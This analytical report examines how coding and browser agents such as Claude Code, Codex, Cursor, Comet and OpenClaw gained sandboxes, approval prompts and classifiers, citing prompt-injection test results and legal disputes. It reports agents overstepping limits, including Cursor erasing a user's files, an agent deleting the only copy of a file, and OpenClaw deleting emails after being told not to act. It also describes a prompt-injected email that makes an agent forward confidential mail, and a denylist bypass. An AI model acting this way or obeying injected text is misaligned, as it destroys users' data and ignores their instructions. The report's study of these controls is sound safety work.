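| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

These results are stronger evidence for Anthropic's models than for its permission system. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack in bypass mode, so auto mode had almost nothing to improve. The Codex results are better evidence that controls help, since the attack success rate was 69% lower with automatic review than with full access. But full access also removes the sandbox, so the test can't show how much of that improvement came from the reviewer.

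Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser through its own software, without the safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. Anthropic therefore describes the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of everything that protects a customer. OpenAI's reviewer examines only actions that already need approval, and an outside tool's labels partly determine which of its actions do. The custom connection may therefore have kept some harmful actions from reaching the reviewer, which could help explain the gap between OpenAI's own 99.3% figure and the Trajectory result. At that rate, the reviewer would have let through about one of the 137 attacks that succeeded under full access, but 42 succeeded with automatic review on.

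The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, and the ten runs of each were not independent tests. Codex's 42 failures could have come from as few as five scenarios. A system with no failures in all 72 could still be vulnerable in up to about 4% of similar scenarios. The attackers had tuned their methods against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7. This might have made the test harder for the newer Claude models, or easier if Anthropic had since fixed Opus 4.7's weaknesses. Nobody tested Codex in its default mode, with a person approving requests.

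The result also dates quickly. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on 17 July, and Anthropic acknowledged that OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer shortly before the results came out. Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog about Codex, describes a 5 August update that tightened automatic review for models with strong hacking abilities. The 5.83% is a reasonable estimate for one model, one version and one unusual browser setup, but a poor basis for ranking the two products in December.

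### Why OpenAI could start with a sandbox

OpenAI entered this market second. Willison's first impression of Codex was that it looked like OpenAI's version of Claude Code, and by April 2025 anyone could see how Claude Code worked and how often it interrupted its users. In this case, competition may have encouraged OpenAI to include a control, the sandbox. A later entrant can design around a complaint that the first company discovers only after launch, and it also needs to set its product apart. OpenAI advertised full automatic approval that was "safe + secure" because of the sandbox.

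This explanation is an inference, and the timing weakens it somewhat. Fifty-one days is a short time to study a rival and build a response, and OpenAI had probably started work before Claude Code came out. Security experience within OpenAI may also have mattered. Fouad Matin, who worked on the command-line version, had run a security startup for six years before joining the company, according to AI Engineer's *Safety and security for agents that execute code*, an account of his 2025 talk.

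The sandbox also took little work to build on a Mac, because Codex used `sandbox-exec`, a program that Apple already included in macOS, although Apple's manual listed it as deprecated. This explains how OpenAI could include a sandbox at launch, but not why Anthropic launched without one in February, when it could have used the same program.

The differences between operating systems are more informative, because OpenAI faced the same rivals on all of them but had a sandbox at launch only where the system supplied a convenient one. Windows had no single ready-made protection that suited a coding agent (InfoQ, 2026), so OpenAI built its own from several parts, including dedicated user accounts and firewall rules (Vaughan, *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox*, 2026). By November 2026 the sandbox covered all three systems (Bolin, *Inside the Codex sandbox*, 2026).

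Engineering difficulty explains much of why the Windows sandbox came late, but not why OpenAI let Codex run on Windows before the sandbox was ready. OpenAI could have kept Windows users inside the Linux environment for a few more months. Pressure from rivals and demand from developers who use Windows are both plausible reasons it didn't.

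## Cursor: automatic command execution before a sandbox

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, made by a San Francisco company of the same name. In December 2024, two months before Anthropic released Claude Code, Cursor began letting its agent run commands without asking the user. Mac users got a sandbox about ten months later, and Windows users got one after that. This is the order critics describe, although automatic execution was optional during those ten months.

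### Two lists and no boundary

Cursor (2024) introduced "Yolo Mode" on 17 December 2024 with one line in its changelog, which said the agent could now run terminal commands automatically. Users had to turn the mode on. Otherwise, Cursor required them to approve each command and recommended reading it first. According to Cursor's *0.46.x · Changelog*, a later version extended the mode to tools from connected outside services. The agent stopped after 25 tool calls until the user pressed "continue". Continuing counted as a new request, so the limit may have had as much to do with cost as with safety.

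Users could restrict the mode with an allowlist and a denylist, but neither limited which files a running command could reach. In the forum thread *Give Cursor Full Control*, one person warned that Cursor had no technical restriction on what the agent could edit, and recommended opening only the project at hand. In *Cursor YOLO deleted everything in my computer*, a user reported that the agent failed to delete some old files and then erased everything, including Cursor itself. The first person to reply asked about file-deletion protection, a separate setting that stops the agent from deleting files automatically. This is one user's account, but Cursor then had no boundary that would have limited such a command once it started.

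Researchers at Backslash Security found that Cursor's denylist could be bypassed. Cursor removed the denylist in version 1.3, which the fan site Cursor Fan (2025) dates to 29 July 2025. Backslash credits its own findings for the removal.

Users lost a false assurance but didn't yet get anything stronger. For the next three months, the allowlist was the main protection for people who let the agent run commands automatically, though Cursor said in its documentation that it did not consider the allowlist a security control. It also advised against "Run Everything", the setting that ignores the allowlist.

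### Why Cursor turned to a sandbox

Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, an announcement on the company's forum, explains that users had allowlisted patterns so broad that the agent got far more permission than they probably intended. Some had allowed an entire shell, a program that runs other programs, so a single entry covered nearly any command. Cursor considered making the rules much more detailed but decided instead to limit what a command could access.

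On a Mac, the new sandbox used Seatbelt, a macOS feature that Codex had used since April 2025. A sandboxed command could read most files on the computer but write only to the open project and a temporary folder, and it had no network access. The agent needed the user's approval to run anything outside the sandbox.

Cursor said that the sandbox "maintains the existing level of security" while interrupting users less, so it presented the change mainly as a way to give the agent more autonomy rather than as a fix for an unsafe product. The company later reported that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Like Anthropic's 84% figure, this measures convenience, not accidents prevented. The two percentages aren't comparable, because an agent can stop for reasons other than a permission prompt.

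Two entries in public catalogues of security flaws, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) and Rapid7's *CVE-2026-50548*, record sandbox weaknesses that Cursor fixed in versions 2.5 and 3.0.

In version 2.0, sandboxed commands had no internet access. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the default now allows them to connect to a built-in list of sites, mostly ones that developers use to download software. Since 1 October 2026, users have been able to make the agent ask before it reads files outside the project, but this setting is off by default.

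### The lag by platform and plan

The sandbox was in beta on the Mac by 14 October 2025. It became the default there in version 2.0, which Bloomberg's *AI Coding Leader Cursor Says New Agent Fields Tougher Tasks* (2025) dates to 29 October. At first it was the default only on the individual plans (Pro, Pro Plus and Ultra).

Team and Enterprise customers got the sandbox later. In December, Cursor announced Linux support "in addition to macOS" in a list of features for large companies, *Enterprise Insights, Billing Groups, Service Accounts, and Improved Security Controls* (2025). The wording suggests that Enterprise customers already had the Mac version. For Team plans, the best evidence is a complaint from early 2026, in the forum thread *No option to use allowlist without sandbox*, that the plain allowlist had disappeared from those plans.

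On 18 February 2026 Cursor published a post about its sandbox on all three operating systems. But according to Plushcap's summary of the post, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Windows users needed WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, while Cursor was still working on a native version.

| Version of the sandbox | Date | Lag from 17 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mac, beta | By 14 October 2025 | At most 301 days |
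| Mac, individual plans, on by default | 29 October 2025 | 316 days |
| Mac, Enterprise plans | Probably by December 2025 | More than 316 days |
| Mac, Team plans | Probably by early 2026 | More than 316 days |
| Linux | December 2025 | About 12 months |
| Windows, through WSL2 | By 18 February 2026 | At most 428 days |
| Native Windows | Not available on 29 May 2026 | More than 17 months |

These lags start when the agent could first run commands without approval, so the closest comparison is with Claude Code's bypass mode, which existed for at least 140 days before Anthropic released a sandbox.

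The critics' charge holds for people who turned on YOLO mode, but not really for Mac users on individual plans who kept the default settings. Those users approved every command until 29 October 2025, when Cursor stopped asking about most commands and, at the same time, began running them in a sandbox, the main control on automatic execution.

Engineering difficulty is a weak explanation for the delay on the Mac, since Seatbelt was already part of macOS in December 2024. But Cursor offers models from several companies, and it also had to get the agent to understand why a sandboxed command had failed and what to try next. Even in version 2.0, some models didn't support the sandbox, and Cursor used the allowlist for those instead. This work could explain some of the ten months, but Cursor could have offered an optional sandbox earlier for the models that supported it.

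### Complaints from both directions

Some users thought the new default gave the agent too much freedom. In the thread *Dangerous change in last update!*, a user reported that the agent had made a commit (an entry in a project's permanent history) even though that command wasn't on the allowlist. A reply explained that commands in the sandbox skip the allowlist. It also said that the sandbox doesn't affect the user's real files, which was wrong for files in the project. The user pointed out that the commit was real, and worried about unreviewed code entering the project under a person's name.

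Another user had opened an entire disk as the project and found that the agent could run any command there. In *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, Cursor replied that the project folder is the boundary, so opening the whole disk "kind of breaks the safety model". The user then asked about companies that keep all their code in one enormous project. The objection is fair, because the most valuable thing on such a company's machine may be inside the project folder.

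Other users wanted to turn off the sandbox because tasks failed in it. The Windows user who started the thread about the missing allowlist reported that the agent almost always tried a command in the sandbox, failed, and then asked for permission to run it outside. Another user in that thread needed software from private servers and didn't want to give Cursor the passwords. In June 2026 a user in *Deep dive on sandbox* called the sandbox "just a useless obstacle" for work such as running integration tests.

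The sandbox may even have contributed to an accident. In *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, JenC reported losing a file that had taken hours to write. According to the agent, the sandbox made a backup command fail partway through, and the agent then deleted the incomplete backup, which contained the only copy. JenC recovered the file by having the agent replay the conversation. An agent's account of its own mistake isn't very reliable, but a command that fails halfway can plausibly do more harm than one that finishes.

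People on both sides often asked for an allowlist without a sandbox. The first group wanted Cursor to ask for approval before running any command not on the list, and the second wanted listed commands to run without obstruction. The old allowlist remained available under the setting "Legacy Terminal Tool", which several users found only through the forum. On 22 May 2026, Cursor made the sandbox an optional part of its Allowlist mode, which mostly resolved the issue. In the same release, it stopped offering "Ask Every Time" to new users, although an empty allowlist has the same effect.

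None of this shows how common either complaint was, since people who are happy with a default rarely write to a forum about it.

### Auto-review's three checks

Cursor released Auto-review on 29 May 2026 and made it the default for new users. It reached the command-line version on 22 June, according to Tech Dev Notes' *CLI Changelog* (2026). Auto-review applies to shell commands, requests to fetch web pages and calls to connected services. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes three checks, in this order:

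1. **Allowlist.** If the user has already allowed the action, it runs immediately.
2. **Sandbox.** If the action can work within the sandbox's limits, it runs there without a prompt.
3. **Classifier.** A second model reviews everything else. It can let the action run, tell the agent to try another approach, or pass the decision to the user.

In the failing test example, the test command would normally run in the sandbox. If the agent then tried to install a tool for the whole computer, the classifier would review the command because it would have to write outside the project. The classifier also reviews requests to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, which the user had to approve under version 2.0.

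The classifier is a small model, because a slow one would delay every action it reviews. It can open files in the project before deciding, which helps when a command runs a script, since the command may look the same whether or not the script is harmless. As in Claude Code and Codex, a blocked agent learns the reason and can look for a safer route.

Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption. They contrast this with some business customers who previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked. The improvement is probably real, but its size is hard to judge because the 7% figure counts conversations, while the 40% figure counts actions and comes from only some customers.

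A low interruption rate doesn't by itself show that the classifier is safe. Gomes and McPeak tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from Cursor's own staff, along with synthetic cases of rare dangers such as reading passwords or changing live data, but they don't report how many harmful actions it let through. Anthropic and OpenAI published miss rates for their classifiers, so Cursor's is the hardest of the three to judge.

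Cursor tells users to treat Auto-review as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". For strict control, it recommends Allowlist mode and manual approval.

Auto-review also leaves part of the original allowlist problem unsolved. An allowed action skips both the sandbox and the classifier, so an overly broad entry still allows every action it covers. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, suspends very broad allow rules. But Cursor users now have less reason to write such rules, because most commands run in the sandbox without a prompt.

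Cursor advises users who want strict control to stay in Allowlist mode, but the way it promoted Auto-review could switch them out of that mode by accident. In June 2026, Paul_Boudreaux complained in *Run mode not respected* that a permission prompt now included a pre-ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review". A user in Allowlist mode who approved one command without unticking the box switched to Auto-review for all later work. Cursor replied that the box was "an intentional nudge" and acknowledged that it wasn't clear enough about consent. It also defended Auto-review, saying that risky commands still went through the other checks.

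That defence covers Auto-review's safety but doesn't address the complaint about who had chosen it. Approval fatigue makes the design worse, because people who have stopped reading prompts are the most likely to miss the box. Cursor's documentation may have added to the confusion. After Auto-review came out, a Cursor security page still listed approval as the default for terminal commands, which was no longer true for new users of the desktop app.

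### Cloud agents

Cursor's cloud agents never ask the user to approve an action. Each one works in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own. Cursor had offered remote agents since at least July 2025, at first under the name Background Agents. The version it released on 24 February 2026 gave each agent a full desktop, where it can run the software it writes and record a video of the result. The control lag for these new abilities was zero, as it was for the cloud versions of Claude Code and Codex.

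In *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, Nelle and Robbins describe an agent that needed to test a web page Cursor had hidden behind a setting. The agent turned the setting off in its own copy of the software, which ran in a virtual machine, then tested the page and turned the setting back on before submitting the code. Turning the setting off on a live website could have shown customers an unfinished page, but doing so in the virtual machine affected nobody. By then, agents working this way were writing more than 30% of the pull requests Cursor merged into its own code.

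The virtual machine protects the user's computer, but the agent's code eventually leaves the virtual machine. The main check is then human review of the pull request, which may be weakening. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on the public code-sharing site GitHub, found that 60% of merged pull requests from Cursor's agents had a human reviewer in a sample from May and early June 2026, compared with 40% in a sample from mid-July to mid-August. In more established projects, the share fell from 87.5% to 70.7%. These figures are only a rough guide because each sample had 120 pull requests and companies may review private code more carefully.

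Nelle and Robbins expect that agents will eventually merge their own changes, manage releases and monitor live systems. A virtual machine would do little to contain mistakes in that work, because the agent would need access to the live systems.

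## Browser agents: full releases and limited trials

A browser agent opens web pages, clicks links and fills in forms for its user. The sandboxes that Codex and Cursor use do little to contain one, because most of what it can damage is on other companies' servers rather than on the user's computer. The agent reaches the user's email, bank and shopping accounts through the user's own logins.

### Why a sandbox doesn't protect an account

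Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email, apparently from a supplier, contains a prompt injection telling the agent to forward confidential messages to an outside address. If the agent obeys, it uses the same "forward" button the user would. A sandbox on the computer would probably not block this, because it looks like ordinary traffic to a site the user has approved. The email service probably wouldn't either, since the request comes from a logged-in customer.

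Anthropic says browsing makes prompt injection more dangerous because any page, advertisement or embedded document might carry an attack, and because a compromised agent can take many different actions. Coding agents also read text written by strangers, but Codex can work with network access turned off, while a browser agent needs the network to do its job.

A partial solution is to give the agent a separate browser profile with none of the user's logins. Claude Code's built-in browser works this way, as 9to5Mac points out, whereas Anthropic's Chrome extension uses sites where the user is already signed in. An isolated profile is the closest thing to a sandbox for accounts, but an agent confined to one can't answer the user's email. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent runs on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. This protects the files on the user's own machine, but presumably not any account the user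 signs in to on the virtual one.

The remaining controls depend on somebody's judgment. The product can ask the user before consequential actions, block the agent from certain sites, scan pages for prompt injections, or have a classifier review each action.

### Six launches

| Product | First release | First users | What needed approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator | January 2025 | US subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan | Significant actions, such as placing an order |
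| Perplexity's Comet | 9 July 2025 | Subscribers to the $200-a-month Max plan | Nothing documented at the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Paying subscribers | Sensitive actions, such as checkout |
| Anthropic's Chrome extension | 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Publishing, purchasing and sharing personal data |
| OpenAI's Atlas browser | October 2025 | Mac users, with the agent for paying subscribers | The user had to watch on some sensitive sites |
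| Google's agent in Chrome | January 2026 | Paying subscribers in the US | Purchases and social media posts, among others |

All six products started with restricted access, mostly through a high price. A high price limits how many people a flawed product can hurt, but it doesn't commit the company to fixing the flaws before lowering the price. Perplexity made Comet free in October 2025.

### Comet: no documented approval step

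Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, built Comet as a complete browser with an assistant inside. It launched on 9 July, according to Managing IP. According to the 2025 AI Agent Index, which covers information available up to the end of that year, Comet worked on its own once the user had given it a task, and users couldn't easily step in until it finished. The Index contrasts this with ChatGPT agent, which stopped for approval at checkout.

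They also found no safety evaluation of Comet, no outside testing, and no sandbox or other containment. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but no safety results for Comet itself. Security researchers found several prompt injection vulnerabilities in the browser during 2025.

If the survey is right, Comet had gone at least 175 days without an approval step by the end of 2025. The survey relied on public information and did not test the products, so Comet may have asked for confirmation in situations that Perplexity hadn't documented. Even then, Perplexity had not told people when Comet would ask, so they had to decide whether to trust it with their accounts without that information.

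Comet's maker disclosed little about its safety, as was common among browser agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 60% of the safety questions they asked about browser agents, although the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* puts the share at 64%. In it, Staufer warns that without such disclosures, vulnerabilities "may only come to light when they are exploited."

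### Anthropic's trial with 1,000 users

Anthropic began with a much smaller release. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes an extension that let users choose which sites Claude could access and asked for their permission before high-risk actions. The extension blocked some categories of site altogether, including financial services. Users could also turn on an experimental "autonomous mode", which asked less often but kept some safeguards for the most sensitive actions.

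Anthropic tested autonomous mode with 123 attacks drawn from 29 scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, a malicious email led Claude to delete the user's messages without asking. With the safeguards, the rate fell to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, it fell from 35.7% to zero.

Publishing these numbers invited criticism. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when it would be a good idea to release such an agent without completely reliable protection. Some arithmetic supports this. If each attack has an 11.2% chance of success and the attacks are independent, an agent that meets ten of them has about a 70% chance of falling for at least one:

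*1 − (1 − 0.112)¹⁰ ≈ 0.70*

Real attacks aren't independent, and most users probably won't encounter ten of them. But an attacker can place the same injection where thousands of agents will read it, and needs only some of them to follow it. Willison also noted that Anthropic didn't recommend autonomous mode, so the 11.2% figure does not apply to the extension's default settings.

Anthropic mostly agreed that the rate was too high. It wanted to get these percentages "much closer to zero" before a wider release, though it didn't commit to a number. The extension then reached more people in stages:

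| Date | Who could use it | Latest published attack success rate, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers (beta) | About 1% |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans (beta) | About 1%, from November |
| August 2026 | All paid plans (full release) | 0% to 0.3%, depending on the model |

The November date comes from VOI's *Anthropic Officially Brings Claude to Chrome to All Paying Users* (2025) and the December one from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025).

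### Why the attack rates aren't comparable

The figures in the last column of that table fall steadily towards zero, but they don't all come from the same test. The November figure came from an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. By August 2026, Anthropic's newest models resisted every attack in the company's original evaluation, even without extra safeguards, so Anthropic retired that evaluation. The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, people hired to find weaknesses in a system.

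Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell for 16.7% of the attacks that reached it in the new test, running with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had in November 2025. That November, Anthropic had published a rate of about 1% for the same model. Some of the difference may come from changes in the model's settings and in how Anthropic counts a success, but stronger attacks are the obvious explanation. So the extension released to all paying customers in December was probably much easier to hijack than the 1% suggested, at least for a skilled attacker.

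The newer models did far better on the same test than models did in 2025. Without extra safeguards, 3.8% of attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded. With the page scanner and the action classifier turned on, no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic rated as low severity. But the November result is a good reason not to assume that a new kind of attack would also have a 0% chance of success. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports an attack success rate of less than 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8, from internal tests that combine known techniques.

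Anthropic ran all these tests itself. Claude models also did well in the Trajectory Labs comparison, which offers some outside support but didn't include the extension.

The full release also made the extension more autonomous. By default, a classifier now approves actions in place of the user, as in Claude Code's auto mode. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, Claude still asks the user before certain costly or irreversible actions, such as purchases. On Enterprise plans, the extension is off until an administrator turns it on. The classifier arrived with the new default, so there was no lag between the two. However, it came about a year after the experimental autonomous mode of August 2025, which only 1,000 people could use for the first three months.

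### What did the slower release cost?

Most customers had a short wait. Max subscribers outside the trial got the extension after 90 days, and other paying customers got it after 114. The full release took a year, but by then all paying customers had had access to the beta for about eight months. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic lost many customers to Comet or ChatGPT in the meantime.

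It is also hard to say how much the trial improved safety. Attack rates fell between August and November, while Anthropic improved its safeguards and released Opus 4.5, which resisted injections better than earlier models. Some of the drop would have come with the new model even without the trial.

Rivals don't seem to have changed course. OpenAI released Atlas while Anthropic's trial was still running, and Google's agent followed in January. Nothing in the dates suggests that Anthropic's example slowed either company, though it may have. OpenAI had also published test results, having included a prompt injection test in its safety report on Operator seven months before Anthropic's trial.

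Competition may have affected the trial. When Anthropic announced the pilot, it cited the fact that other browser agents were "already emerging" as a reason the safety work was urgent. It released the extension to all Max subscribers about a month after Atlas came out, and to all other paying customers 24 days later, while still warning that a 1% attack rate "represents meaningful risk." The timing could be a coincidence. Anthropic also waited to expand access until its measured attack rate had fallen by about 90%, which suggests that competition was not its only concern.

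### Lockdown Mode: safety by turning the agent off

OpenAI's main later addition is Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that removes autonomy and is meant for people who handle sensitive information. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it. The setting became available on Enterprise and several other institutional plans on 13 February 2026, about seven months after ChatGPT agent was released. Personal accounts began to get it on 4 June.

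In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only OpenAI's stored copies of web pages. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker can't use a prompt injection to extract the user's data through browsing. The setting also turns off or limits other features that could leak data, including file downloads, live connections to other services, and Agent Mode. On institutional plans, administrators can choose which connected apps stay available and what ChatGPT may do in them.

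Lockdown Mode is the kind of fixed rule that Willison wanted for coding agents. But users can't have the agent shop for them while the mode is on, so it protects the data in ChatGPT without making a browser agent safer to use. OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most people.

On the same day, OpenAI began putting a uniform "Elevated Risk" label on certain features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. It acknowledged that some features that use the network carry risks the industry hasn't fully addressed, and argued that users should decide whether to accept them. The label stays until OpenAI judges that its safeguards are good enough for general use. Critics might call the label an admission that OpenAI released these features before it considered the risk solved, but it gives users more information than Perplexity's silence about Comet.

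### Amazon v. Perplexity

All the controls so far settle what the user allows the agent to do. Amazon argues that a website's permission matters as well.

Amazon says it first asked Perplexity in November 2024 to stop sending shopping agents to its store, according to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent*. Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025, but Perplexity allegedly got around the block. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet hid that it was an agent, which made security risks harder to manage. It also objected that Perplexity's terms claimed broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Perplexity said it stored login details locally (Insurance Journal, 2025). Amazon sued in November 2025.

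Perplexity has argued that AI assistants act as the user would and "work just like a human assistant", so they need not follow the instructions that websites publish for automated visitors. After the lawsuit, it accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor, to have an assistant", according to Customer Experience Dive.

The comparison is somewhat persuasive. A shop would have a weak case for turning away a customer's human assistant, and Amazon has a commercial interest in customers seeing its own recommendations. Amazon instead compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it argues must respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Comet resembles both a human assistant and a delivery app, because it follows one customer's instructions but belongs to a company that offers the same service to many.

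Perplexity's comparison of Comet to a human assistant does less to justify how much freedom Comet had. Most people would expect a human assistant to check with them before spending much of their money, and the assistant would be unlikely to obey an order hidden in a product page. An agent that worked like a human assistant would need more approval steps than Staufer and colleagues could find in Comet.

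The courts have mostly dealt with the narrower issue of whether Perplexity broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of Amazon's store. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court reasoned Perplexity lacked Amazon's authorisation, even if Amazon's customers had given theirs. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order about a week later and overturned it on 4 August.

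The appeals court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about where to click. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers and that the assistant was a tool, "however advanced". It worried that the opposite reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. But it also wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service.

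Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling for Perplexity, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (quoted in Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling settled only whether Amazon could keep the court order while the case continued. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, in which it relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it.

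The ruling may lead developers to choose designs that are harder to contain. Ropes & Gray advise that an agent carries less risk under the hacking law if the user's own device, rather than the developer's servers, contacts the website. But an agent in the user's own browser often shares the user's logins, while one on the developer's servers is at least separate from the user's computer.

Amazon's complaint about identification points to a more direct conflict between competition and control. ChatGPT agent was the only one of the 30 products in the index to attach a digital signature to its requests, which lets a website confirm where they came from. Signatures would let websites set their own limits for agents, but they also make an agent easy to block. A company that identifies its agent therefore risks losing access to shops that a rival's unidentified agent can still use. Websites can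 sometimes block unidentified agents too. Amazon blocked Muse, which it says doesn't identify itself either.

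## OpenClaw and personal agents: an open-source project and the companies that followed

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Like a coding agent, it can run commands, but it can also act in the user's email and other accounts, which a sandbox on the computer does little to protect. Its sandbox is off by default, and for most of 2026 its commands ran without permission prompts. Nobody was selling OpenClaw, so it is a useful test of the claim that competition between companies produces the gap between autonomy and permission controls.

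### A weekend project with 366,000 stars

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published OpenClaw's first code on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay, short for "WhatsApp Relay". The project became Clawdis in December, Clawdbot on 2 January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. Steinberger wrote in the announcement of the OpenClaw name that "Clawd" was a pun on Claude, and that Anthropic's lawyers had asked for a different name.

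*Agents Unleashed* traces the project's sudden popularity to a late-January post on Hacker News, a technology forum. By 30 January the project had drawn 2 million visitors in one week and had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub. Users star a project to bookmark it, so stars measure interest rather than how many people run the program. By May, according to Pirch and colleagues, the project had 366,200 stars and was the sixth most-starred on the site.

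A program called the Gateway runs continuously on the user's machine. It waits for a message, a scheduled time or a regular "heartbeat", then starts the agent's loop, so the agent can start work while the user is asleep. Text files on the computer hold the agent's personality, memories and rules. Users can add skills, which are written instructions for new kinds of tasks and may include programs.

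### Strict about senders, loose about actions

OpenClaw has always been fairly strict about who can give the agent instructions. According to OpenClaw's guide *Security* (25 January 2026), the agent ignored messages from an unknown sender until the owner approved a pairing code, and the Gateway accepted connections only from the computer it ran on. The developers reasoned that most failures happened because somebody messaged the agent and it did what they asked, rather than because of clever attacks. On the first day, a friendly tester asked the agent to list the files in the home folder, and it posted the whole list to a group chat.

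The project placed far fewer limits on what the agent could do. The guide warned that no setup was "perfectly secure" and advised users to start with the smallest access that worked, but its example of a personal agent had full access and no sandbox. The guide also acknowledged that checking the sender doesn't stop a prompt injection in a web page or email that the owner asks the agent to read.

OpenClaw (2026) documented a sandbox on 8 January, at most 45 days after the first code and about three weeks before the project became famous. Claude Code took 238 days to reach the same point. But OpenClaw's sandbox was optional, and the settings around it were confusing. In an early version of OpenClaw's *Exec tool* page, the default location for running commands was "sandbox", but with sandboxing off, commands ran directly on the user's computer and needed no approval. The page pointed this out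 under the word "Important".

The sandbox stayed off by default through all the changes below, but the rules on approval changed several times.

| When | Commands on the user's computer, by default | New option |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Ran without a prompt | Prompts, if the user configured them |
| Probably between February and early April | Prompt for any command not on the allowlist | |
| Version 2026.4.2, early April | Ran without a prompt | |
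| By the end of May | Ran without a prompt | Classifier approval |
| Version 2026.8.1, 30 August | Ran without a prompt | Four permission levels for each session |

The April change, which loosened limits on what the agent could do, runs against the usual pattern, in which a control arrives late but then stays. OpenClaw (2026) announced it in one line of the release notes, which called the new default "YOLO mode" and gave no reason for it. Control lag doesn't measure such reversals, because it stops counting once a control becomes the default. Days earlier, in version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw (2026) had tightened the rules on what users could install, blocking new skills and plugins if a scan found dangerous code or failed to finish.

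OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* later called the default no-prompt mode "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use" and introduced a mode in which a second model reviews commands that aren't on the allowlist. But the project kept the default, on the principle that it should protect people "without taking away operator choice". The reviewer could at first approve only low-risk commands, but according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, it can now approve medium-risk ones too.

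The August release, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026), gave users much finer control over permissions. Each session can have read-only, guarded, workspace or full access. Users can see and revoke standing approvals for recurring tasks, and a reusable approval can be limited to one exact command in one folder. Existing sessions kept their old settings unless someone changed them, so long-time users benefited least by default.

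OpenClaw's *Security*, the current version of the guide, calls the project's defaults "conservative". That is reasonable for the rules on who can reach the agent, but hard to reconcile with OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, which confirms that sandboxing is off and that commands run on the user's computer without prompts. *The trust boundary* justifies this on the grounds that OpenClaw is a personal assistant for "one trusted operator". But trusting the operator does not protect against the agent misunderstanding or forgetting what the operator wanted.

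### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She used OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks before connecting it to her real one. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, which quotes her posts, she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

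The agent began deleting mail anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes by hand. Her post about this on X on 23 February 2026 had close to 10 million views by early March. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) covers the reaction. Windows Central puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database entry *Summer Yue* records only that the agent "attempted to delete" them.

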